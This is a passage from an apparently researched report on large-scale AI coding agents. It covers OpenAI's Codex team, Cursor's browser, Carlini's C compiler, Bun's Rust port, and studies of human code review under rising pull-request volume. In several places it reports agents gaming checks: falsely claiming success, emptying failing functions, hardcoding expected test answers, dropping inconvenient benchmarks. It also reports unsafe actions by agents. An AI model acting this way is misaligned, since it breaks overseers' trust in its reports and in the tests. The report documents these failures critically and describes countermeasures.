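One mistake can become a permanent check. When a missing time limit sets off an alert, Lopopolo asks Codex to add the limit and update the reliability guide to require one on every network call. Reviewer agents can then use the guide.

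Rules like this are easy to add, and one of the podcast's hosts worried that the team would apply a rule everywhere before anyone had thought of the exceptions. Lopopolo replied that the agents' instructions allow them to push back. The team also leaves many choices to Codex. It requires Codex to check incoming data, for example, but doesn't specify which software library to use. The resulting code doesn't always match the engineers' style, but Lopopolo accepts this as long as the code is correct and future agents can work with it.

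### Review by agents, and few barriers to merging

Before it merges a change, Codex reviews its own work and asks other agents to review it, including some that specialise in subjects such as security or reliability. It revises the code and asks them again until they approve it. People may review a pull request, but the team doesn't require it.

Early versions of this loop did not always end, because the agent that wrote the code acted on every comment. The team told the reviewers to lean towards merging and to report only problems above a certain severity, and let the writing agent postpone or reject comments. These changes keep work moving, but they must also let some faults through, and Lopopolo does not say how many.

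Few other checks can hold up a merge. If a test fails only some of the time, agents often rerun it and carry on. Lopopolo argues that agents produce changes far faster than people can examine them, so waiting is worse than correcting a mistake later. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with a low output.

The policy also depends on how much harm a mistake can do. This product is a desktop application, and merged changes do not go straight to users. A person decides when to prepare a release, and a person must approve a short test of the finished application before the team distributes it. That gives the team time to catch a bad merge. A service that releases each merged change to customers within minutes would not have that protection.

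Lopopolo told Latent Space that most human review now takes place after the merge, so the "0% human review" in the podcast's subtitle is an overstatement. He compared himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organisation, who reads a sample of the code to see which teams need help. Some changes still reach a person before the merge, as the team's later work on Symphony shows.

The team built Symphony because its engineers were tired of switching between agents. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) write in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* that most people could comfortably manage three to five sessions before switching became painful. That is slightly more than most of Long and colleagues' interviewees ran. Symphony starts an agent for every open task in the team's issue tracker, its list of work to be done, and restarts agents that crash or get stuck.

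When the agent finishes, it can pass the change to a person, often with a video of the new feature. The person accepts the change or sends it back. If it is sent back, the engineers try to work out what went wrong and fix the cause, and then Symphony deletes the work and starts again. Lopopolo wants this review to take little effort. He described glancing at the changed lines and thinking, "Sure thing. Send it." This resembles the skimming that Dhanorkar and colleagues observed, except that the reviewer often also has a video, which shows that the feature worked at least once, in the situation the agent chose to record.

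With Symphony, engineers could also no longer correct an agent partway through a task, and Kotliarskyi and colleagues acknowledge that some results missed the goal completely. Engineers still work directly with Codex on ambiguous problems and tasks that need strong judgement.

### Cleaning up after the agents

Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including the poor ones. A clumsy solution in one file can spread to many others, and the code drifts from the design. Lopopolo told Tessl that the problem became pressing when the third engineer joined and pull requests began to arrive faster than the team could review them.

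At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and the amount to clean grew with the amount of code. They began using the day to look for recurring complaints and turn them into documents, automatic checks and reviewer agents. The team also wrote a set of "golden principles" into the repository. Agents now regularly scan the code for departures from these principles, update the quality grades and open small pull requests with corrections. An engineer can review most of these pull requests in under a minute. According to Tessl, a person gives each proposal a thumbs up or down, and the next scan takes the response into account.

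Lopopolo compares untidy code to a high-interest loan that is cheaper to repay in small, regular amounts. Daily corrections also give Codex less time to copy a bad pattern. But the scans work best on problems that somebody has already noticed and described, so a new kind of drift could spread for some time before anyone writes a rule against it.

### What the engineers still did

People set the priorities, turned user feedback into acceptance criteria (the conditions a change must meet before the team accepts it), and judged whether the result was what users needed. For example, if a user complains that search is slow, an engineer has to decide whether this matters more than other complaints, how fast is fast enough, and whether the finished change solves the problem. When an agent failed, an engineer had to work out what was missing, and Codex then wrote the fix.

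Lopopolo told Tessl that he used to spend 50–70% of his time producing code. By June 2026 he was spending roughly 30% on difficult restructuring and new product ideas, another 30% on conversations with customers and a similar share on scheduling and staffing. He still had to step in, most often when a product had no existing screens to build on or the code needed a deep reorganisation. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Jakub Pachocki expresses a similar view. He lets AI run experiments that once took him a week, but would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

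The engineers also had to keep one another informed, since no one was reading all the code. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had very often lost track of its state. A colleague once replaced the tool Codex used to control the application, and Lopopolo didn't notice because Codex seemed to work as before. The team of seven meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to share what has changed, which takes more than five hours of their combined working time.

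### Testing the claims

The claim that the team saved nine-tenths of the time is the hardest to check. No other team built the same product by hand, so the estimate compares five months of real work with an imagined project of about 50 months. If the estimate is right and the first month and a half went ten times slower than hand-coding, the team must have worked at about 14 times the speed of hand-coding for the rest.

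The comparison also assumes that people would have written the same million lines. That total includes documentation, internal tools and some functions that the team had Codex rewrite to avoid depending on outside software. A team of people might have built an equally useful product with less code. The five months may leave out some preparation, since Tessl dates the rule against hand-written code to June 2025, two months before the first code entered the repository.

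The estimate covers time but not the cost of running the models. OpenAI sets no internal limit on how much Lopopolo can use them, and he recommends using at least a billion tokens a day. Latent Space puts the market price of that at about $2,000 to $3,000 a day, which many teams could not afford.

The count of pull requests is more reliable, and the figures roughly agree. Three people who each merged 3.5 a day would reach 1,500 in about 143 days, which is close to five months if they worked weekends. An average team of four would reach the same total in five months without working weekends. Tessl instead reports that output rose from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week. At 3.5 a week, even seven engineers would have merged only about 540 in five months. The 3.5 is probably a daily rate mislabeled as weekly, which would make the rise about fourfold instead of twentyfold.

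A higher count of merged pull requests doesn't show how much more useful the product became. A one-minute clean-up counts the same as a major feature, and the team now has agents that constantly produce clean-ups. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that merged pull requests rose sixfold on some OpenAI teams in the first three weeks with Symphony, but they also write that pull requests are only a means to an end.

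Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, raised a different problem in *Harness Engineering* (2026), published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website. She notes that the measures in OpenAI's account all aim to keep the code tidy and easy to change, and she found no explanation of how the team verified that the product did what it should. She also points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain software.

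This criticism is partly too strong, because Codex ran the application and compared its behaviour before and after a fix. But Codex also wrote the tests, so it could repeat the same misunderstanding of what users wanted in both the code and the tests. Lopopolo said in his talk that checks of the finished application were weak at first because the agents lacked the tools and instructions to download and open it.

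Böckeler replaced her memo in April with a longer article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). She thinks automatic checks reliably catch structural faults such as duplicated code, and that AI reviewers can catch some faults that need interpretation. Neither reliably detects when an agent has misunderstood its instructions or added features that nobody needs. She calls checking how the software behaves "the elephant in the room" and thinks developers who rely on AI-written tests trust them too much. She also asks how a team can tell whether a check that never finds anything means the code is excellent or the check is useless.

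The team also had an unusually easy start because the repository was empty, so the engineers could choose a structure that suited agents and enforce it from the beginning. Böckeler compares adding these controls to an older system with running a fault-finding tool on it for the first time and drowning in alerts. Older systems may need the controls most, but they are also the hardest to add them to. Lopopolo told Latent Space that people had given his article to an agent, asked it to rearrange their own code in the same way and found this "wildly effective", but he offered no measurements.

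A second OpenAI team has since built a product without hand-written code. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Brian Yang described using Codex to build the advertising product in ChatGPT. His team used several layers of tests, isolated environments for the agents and batch reviews of pull requests. The problems he reported included poor-quality code and unsafe actions by agents, and he advised other companies to adopt the method gradually. This shows the approach can work for more than one team, although both had OpenAI's models, staff and budget.

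Neither team's code is old enough to show how it will age. Lopopolo says he doesn't know whether a design that agents maintain will stay coherent over several years. New models can also disrupt setups that worked with earlier ones. When an update let Codex run commands in the background, it became less likely to wait for slow ones, so the team had to get the application's build time under a minute. To do this, the engineers changed the build tool three times in a week.

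## Many agents on one codebase: Cursor, a C compiler and Bun

The OpenAI team started from an empty repository and had to write its own description of what its product should do. In three other projects from 2026, a description of the right result existed before the agents started. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had agents write a web browser, and public standards define how a browser should display a page. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had agents write a C compiler, which he could compare with existing compilers. Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript toolkit Bun, had agents translate it into another programming language while the original program and its tests still worked.

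All three projects used far more agents than one person could follow. The builders had to decide how the agents would divide the job and find out when they had made a mistake.

### Why equal agents slowed each other down

Wilson Lin, the engineer behind Cursor's browser, began by asking one model for a detailed plan and repeatedly telling it to keep going. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the model lost track of the work and often stopped to claim success it had not achieved. It could write good code in small pieces, so he tried running many agents on many pieces.

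The first group had no leader. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, a lock let only one agent change the file at a time.

According to Lin's earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some failed while holding it. Others changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

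As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, if 20 agents work only 2.5 times as fast as one, about 37% of the work must be happening one agent at a time. At that share, even a thousand agents would work only about 2.7 times as fast as one.

Lin then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, but an update failed if another agent had changed the file since it was read. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. A shared list shows which tasks are taken, but it doesn't make any agent responsible for a hard problem or a whole feature.

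### Separating planners from workers

Lin then gave the agents different roles. A planner laid out the work, an executor was responsible for completing it, and workers carried out individual tasks. When the executor had finished, a judge agent decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the initial plan could not change when workers discovered something new.

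Lin therefore merged the planner into the executor and dropped the judge. The combined agent had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge it and decide when the job was done. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and claim too early that it had finished. He concluded that it had too many roles.

The final design has two kinds of agent, planners and workers. A root planner is responsible for the whole job and writes no code. It can hand part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the code and sends back a report that includes any concerns and any departures from the task. Workers don't communicate with one another.

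For example, the planner might assign text display to a subplanner, which creates separate tasks for line breaks and fonts. The worker on line breaks doesn't need to know anything about fonts. If it finds that the two can't be separated, it says so in its report, and the subplanner can create a new task. Most of the coordination happens during planning, and Lin found that most changes did not conflict.

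Lin also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work. Hundreds of workers then had to send their changes through a single agent, so he removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), an interview by the software developer Simon Willison, Lin said about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. At its fastest, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour.

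### When the browser counted as finished

Lin's January post includes a judge in the system, but his follow-up describes a final design without one. In that design, a planner that considers its work complete still receives reports from workers and can create more tasks. Lin told Willison that a person could stop a run once it had started but not steer it. The longest run lasted about a week. Neither post names a test that the browser had to pass before a run could end.

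The agents did get some feedback. The repository contained the official web standards, the compiler for Rust (the language they were writing in) rejected many kinds of mistake, and at an earlier stage the agents compared screenshots of their pages with correct ones.

Lin also chose to tolerate errors. When he required every commit to be entirely correct, one small mistake could stop the whole system, because many agents would abandon their tasks and all try to fix it. When he let small errors through, other agents soon repaired them and the number of errors stayed roughly constant. He said such a project needs a separate clean version, which an agent regularly repairs before release.

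### What outsiders found

Cursor published the code, but at first people had trouble using it. Two days after the January post, the programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to build the browser failed with 34 errors. The programmer found no commit that compiled cleanly among the most recent hundred, and Cursor had not pointed to any version that did.

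This shows that Cursor announced the result before preparing the clean version that Lin's own method requires. It doesn't prove that the browser never compiled, because a hundred commits is about six minutes of work at the peak rate.

Three days later, Cursor had added instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*) followed them and got a working window. Google's home page was legible, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared beside one of them. In the interview a few days later, Lin showed Wikipedia and CNN loading a little slowly. JavaScript, which many websites need, did not work because the agents had switched it off while they built support for it.

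Lin had asked for a browser built from scratch, but the agents also used existing libraries. One agent imported a ready-made JavaScript engine rather than wait for the agents writing one. Lin blamed his instructions, which did not say which parts the agents had to write themselves. For a later run, he listed the libraries they must not use, and that solved the problem.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability (how easy it would be to change), among the worst 5% of systems the company sees, and 2.1 for architecture. The company, which sells software for this kind of analysis, estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. It did not test how accurately the browser displays pages.

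The same analysis values the code at 110 person-years of work, but that estimate is based on the amount of code, so it overstates what the agents achieved if much of the code was unnecessary. Later, embedding-shapes built a browser with a single agent. According to Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026), it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, and it displays ordinary pages without outside Rust libraries. Nobody has compared the two browsers feature by feature, but Cursor's has more than 50 times as much code.

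### A C compiler without a manager agent

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C language. They worked for two weeks without internet access, over nearly 2,000 sessions, and using the model cost just under $20,000. Their compiler was 100,000 lines of Rust and could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

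Carlini used no planner. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session as soon as the last one ended. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system accepted the first file and the other agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted its task file.

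Carlini's system also used locks, and they worked although Lin's had failed, probably because of what each lock covered. At Cursor, one lock covered the whole list, so every agent had to queue for it. In Carlini's system, each lock covered one task, so an agent that found a task taken could start another immediately. His agents also had many separate tasks to choose from, because each failing test was one. An agent usually picked the most obvious remaining problem.

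A few agents had standing jobs instead. One removed duplicated code, another maintained the documentation, and a third criticised the design as an experienced Rust programmer might. Others worked on making the compiler and the programs it produced faster.

### How tests steered the agents

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment the agents worked in. He warns that Claude will solve the wrong problem unless the check on a task is nearly perfect. He collected existing test suites for C compilers, wrote scripts that compiled well-known open-source programs, and added tests when he saw agents making a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

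He also made the tests print only a few lines and save the details in a file the agent could search, because thousands of lines of output would fill its working memory. Claude can't tell how much time has passed and would run tests for hours, so a quick option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could detect when it had broken something, and other agents' samples covered other tests.

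The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one large problem rather than the hundreds of small ones in a test suite. All 16 agents hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's work.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established C compiler. A new test compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, at least one of them was faulty, and the agent could compile some of them with GCC instead and try again. With 64 files and one fault, halving the selection each time finds the faulty file in six steps. Each agent had a different selection, so the agents found different faults and could work in parallel again.

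Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled a particular pair of files. Halving the set of files can miss these faults because they disappear when the two files are in different halves, so the agents had to search for such pairs separately.

### What the compiler could not do

The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could compile the game Doom, but Carlini lists several failures:

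- It could not produce a small enough version of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so it handed that part to GCC.
- Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable.
- The programs it produced were slower than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off.
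- It could not compile every project, and new features and fixes frequently broke something that had worked.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, then looked for mistakes that the tests had missed. His group makes Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs to find compilers that silently produce wrong results. In an early trial by others, Claude's compiler got 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrong.

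Regehr reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked Codex to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, the compiler produced no wrong results on about 200,000 random programs from each tool, so its true failure rate on such programs is probably below about one in 67,000. The fixes were small, so the agents' design was sound enough to correct. But the random programs use only part of C, and Regehr did not check whether Codex's fixes were well written.

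Most of the 11 faults were basic misreadings of C's rules, which he says he would not expect in a serious compiler. Later that month, in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), he put the number of such faults at 34 and argued that the agents would have avoided them if Carlini's tests had included the two random-program tools.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that the compiler also fails to detect many errors in the programs it receives, and pointed to a free collection of tests for such errors. Compiling working programs such as Linux can't reveal this problem because they contain few errors for a compiler to detect.

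### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Sumner's project was a port, a translation of an existing program into another language. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and has more than 22 million monthly downloads. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says he wanted to stop a stream of crashes and memory leaks. Bun was written mostly in Zig, where programmers must remember to release each piece of memory exactly once. The Rust compiler rejects code with many of the mistakes this leads to.

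Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, so his account also advertises his employer's product. The port moved 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. It used about 50 workflows, each a loop that gave agents tasks, had other agents review the results and applied the corrections.

Sumner made two large decisions himself. He chose to translate everything at once, because a gradual change would need temporary code to connect the old and new parts. He also chose to keep Bun's existing structure, so that the Rust looked like the Zig, and to leave improvements for later. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents.

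| Stage | What the agents did | How the work was checked |
|---|---|---|
| Guides | Wrote the translation rules and worked out how long each piece of memory must last | Reviewer agents criticised both documents, and Sumner read them |
| Trial | Translated three files | Two reviewers compared each file with the original and the guides |
| Translation | Translated all 1,448 files, at up to 1,300 lines a minute | Two reviewers read each change before the commit |
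| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 errors | The Rust compiler, then two reviewers |
| First runs | Got the program to start, then each of its commands to work | Crash reports, then two reviewers |
| Local tests | Fixed failing tests, about 100 files at a time | Bun's own tests, then two reviewers |
| Full tests | Fixed failures on six types of computer | The complete test suite, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running |

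The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Nothing worked when the translation ended. Once the full tests began, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner deleted no tests, and he merged the port on 14 May, when every test passed on all six types of computer.

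Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, rather than Zig, so the tests could also check the new version. On one system, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million separate checks.

### How the agents checked one another

In each loop, two agents other than the author reviewed each change. They did not see the author's reasoning and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library, then released it before the library had finished using it. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the fault by reading it.

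Sumner monitored the workflows and read their output. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand, much as Lopopolo's team did at OpenAI. Two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing the same files began running version-control commands that undid one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he told the agents to get the code to compile, some emptied the functions that had errors and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the behaviour stopped.

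At the peak, 64 agents were running. According to the fan-out formula, one person could manage that many only if each agent worked unattended for 63 times as long as it needed attention. Sumner instead supervised the four workflows that contained them, and four is close to the number of sessions most developers manage.

The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He adds that Bun would never have stopped other work for that long, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time.

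### Faults after the merge

By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the team had put a necessary action inside a Zig check that always runs. The matching Rust check is left out of the version that users receive, so the action was left out too. As a result, pages in development sometimes failed to update, but not in test builds.

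Another agent had left a temporary value in place of a calculated one, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit. The change also exposed a small error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

Someone found a less visible fault the day after the merge. *99.8% test coverage, 0.2% undefined behavior* describes a report that the new code allowed undefined behaviour in parts that Rust is supposed to make safe. When undefined behaviour occurs, the language no longer guarantees what the program will do. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) traces the fault to a function that could leave the program pointing to memory it had already released. A program with this fault can still give the right answer in every test. Sumner's team now runs Miri, a tool that looks for such faults, on a growing part of the code.

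Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that are gone from the new one, though work after the merge fixed some of them. Prisma, a company that runs Bun for its customers, tested both versions for one memory leak. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the new version's peaked at about 118 megabytes after 4,096.

Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding 563 Rust file names inside the program. On 19 July, Willison noted that Bun had released the Rust version only as a preview. Many people were therefore using it by then, but mostly through Claude Code.

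### Existing software as the specification

A test oracle is a check that can say automatically whether a result is right. Each project had a specification, but their oracles differed in strength:

| Project | Specification | Strongest automatic check | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Public web standards | The Rust compiler and screenshots of correct pages | Which features mattered, speed, structure |
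| C compiler | C as existing compilers accept it | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Speed of the output, rare cases, rejection of faulty programs |
| Bun | The Zig version | 60,624 existing tests | Behaviour that no test covers |

An agent can run for days without a person if it can detect its own mistakes. When a Bun test failed, the agent had an error message to work from and could look up what the Zig code did. A web standard alone doesn't provide such feedback, so an agent has to interpret the standard and then judge its own page.

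Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gave its agents a stronger check when it built a browser. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing Kitesurf*, the project did not work well until the agents had a solid plan and a clear definition of success. The team then relied on the Web Platform Tests, a large public test suite for browsers.

Lin reports that agents also spent more than three weeks porting Cursor's own editor from one interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed Cursor's existing checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

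An existing program can be an ambiguous specification. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of a C program that adds two numbers whose sum may be too large to store. The original programmer may have known this would never happen, or may have relied on how one compiler handled it. The code alone doesn't show which, so a translator can't be sure what to preserve.

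An oracle can also reject an improvement. One of Bun's tests required an error for a file with 25,000 tables nested inside one another, because the old version could not read that many. The Rust version used less memory and could read the file, so the test failed.

### Where there is no oracle

Regehr thinks the C compiler's output was slow because nothing measured its speed. The agents wrote elaborate optimisations that made very little difference, and no test failed because of this. He suggests counting the instructions each compiled program executes and comparing that with the count for the same program compiled with GCC, though he admits he is only guessing that this would have worked.

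The agents working on Cursor's browser were similarly free to choose what to work on. When Lin told them to implement the standards, they spent time on features that few websites use. They did not consider speed until he set time limits that stopped slow code. The structure of their first version also could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blamed on his specification. He found that firm prohibitions, such as a ban on unfinished code, worked better than reminders to finish.

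Regehr lists software architecture, needless complexity, interface polish and parts of security as qualities that are hard to write checks for. In one project he describes, JustHTML, an agent used a large existing test suite to write a program that reads web pages. The agent settled on a poor structure, and the project's developer had to lead it through a reorganisation by hand. Regehr concludes that people should not yet rely on code from agents where such qualities are important.

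Agents sometimes satisfy a measurement without doing the work, so adding more measurements can create a new problem. Regehr has seen them leave out inconvenient benchmarks and write the expected answers to particular tests into a program. He had more success with pairs of opposing checks. When Codex wrote code that works out facts about a program's values, one check rejected false facts and another rewarded finding more true ones, so neither finding nothing nor guessing freely would satisfy both.

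Sumner had no automatic check for structure either, but Bun's developers had already designed the structure, and he told the agents to copy it. He could then review the port by reading parts of the Zig and Rust side by side and checking that the reviewer agents were catching the differences between the two. Copying the design has left about 4% of the new code in blocks where the Rust compiler relaxes some of its safety rules, often because Bun calls libraries written in C or C++. The team expects to spend time after the release reducing that share.

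## When code arrives faster than people can review it

Sumner's agents could compare the new Bun with the old one. Most software companies have no finished program to compare with, so they rely on tests and on a second engineer who reads each pull request. That worked when writing code took longer than reading it. In 2025 one company set out to double the number of pull requests its engineers produced, and its records show how this affected reviewers.

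### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed medium-sized company that makes customer support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the research and development staff, including several hundred engineers, telling them to use AI to double productivity within twelve months. He chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

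The researchers obtained the company's pull requests and AI tool logs from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company had reached its target in the tenth month.

That doubling includes the effects of everything else that changed over the period. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after she first used an AI tool, then removed the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If her output rose by 50% while theirs rose by 20%, the researchers would attribute a 25% rise to AI (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

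By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as she used it more. At the level of use in April 2026, the result was a 1.46-fold gain, the researchers' main estimate. The announcement itself changed little. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate is clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They could not separate the effect of developers' growing practice from that of improvements in the models over the same months.

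A public target can tempt people to meet it without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into three pull requests. He and colleagues looked for this and did not find it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks don't measure the value of the added code. Spending on Claude Code per pull request also rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

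The researchers call their estimates an upper bound for the industry because the company was enthusiastic about AI, set no spending limit and had many new repositories. The age of the code seems to matter a lot. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. A bank with thirty-year-old systems should probably not plan for its output to double.

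### What happened to the reviewers

Total pull requests grew more than pull requests per developer because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew much less.

| Measured | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
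| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, and approved twice as many as before without commenting.

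The share of pull requests with no human review roughly tripled, from about 11% in early 2025 to 32% later, but their number grew about ninefold because the company was producing more pull requests. For every 100 it produced in early 2025, it later produced about 310, so the number without review rose from about 11 to 99. Over the same period, the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65.

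He and colleagues also found that pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones drew 9% more comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision.

In 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests across the company came to take more than 66 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That figure fell in 2026, but changes that a person had commented on still took longer than before the surge. For those, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company sent fewer changes through careful human review, and late in the study it began to let some through with an AI review and automatic approval.

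Public projects show a similar loss of scrutiny, though studies disagree on whether agents' pull requests merge faster than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that they do, and suggests that they may be narrower in scope. He and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because they adjusted for size and author. A fast merge can also mean that nobody reviewed the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review, and that those from people with little stake in the code passed faster than those from core members.

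*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Review rates were lowest for "fleet operators", the contributors who run many agents. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that were active throughout. Their work got less review than other contributors' even before they had agents.

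### Merge and revert rates

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if reviewers were letting bad code through. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature, relative to other changes. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%.

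The merge rate is weak evidence of quality once approval has become easier to get. The revert rate is better evidence, but people revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and fewer people were reading the code. The company may also have used AI for its safer changes. The researchers conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. They had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to change. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, links AI adoption to both higher throughput and greater instability.

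### Why more code has not meant as much more software

A merged pull request is still some way from a product that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work past merging. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with Microsoft's records of who used its Copilot tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because an apparent non-user from the same year might have been using AI privately.

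They estimated the effects of three generations of tool: autocomplete, agents that work beside the developer, and agents that work alone. Adding the effects together gives these totals for a developer who adopts all three:

| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
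| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure includes no effect from agents that work alone, because they can't release software, and it covers only the minority of developers who were already publishing releases. It also comes from public projects, so it may not hold inside companies.

App stores show a similar gap between supply and use. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. The total ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly level, while the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the added apps are worse or whether users have no more attention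 to give them.

Amdahl's law accounts for much of this, since speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts to set the pace. Demirer and colleagues use a more general version, in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort:

gain at the next stage = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is how many times more material arrives, and θ is the weight of that material in the next stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra material makes up for a shortage of human effort. If σ is 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law, and with θ at 0.75, unlimited material could at most quadruple the next stage's output.

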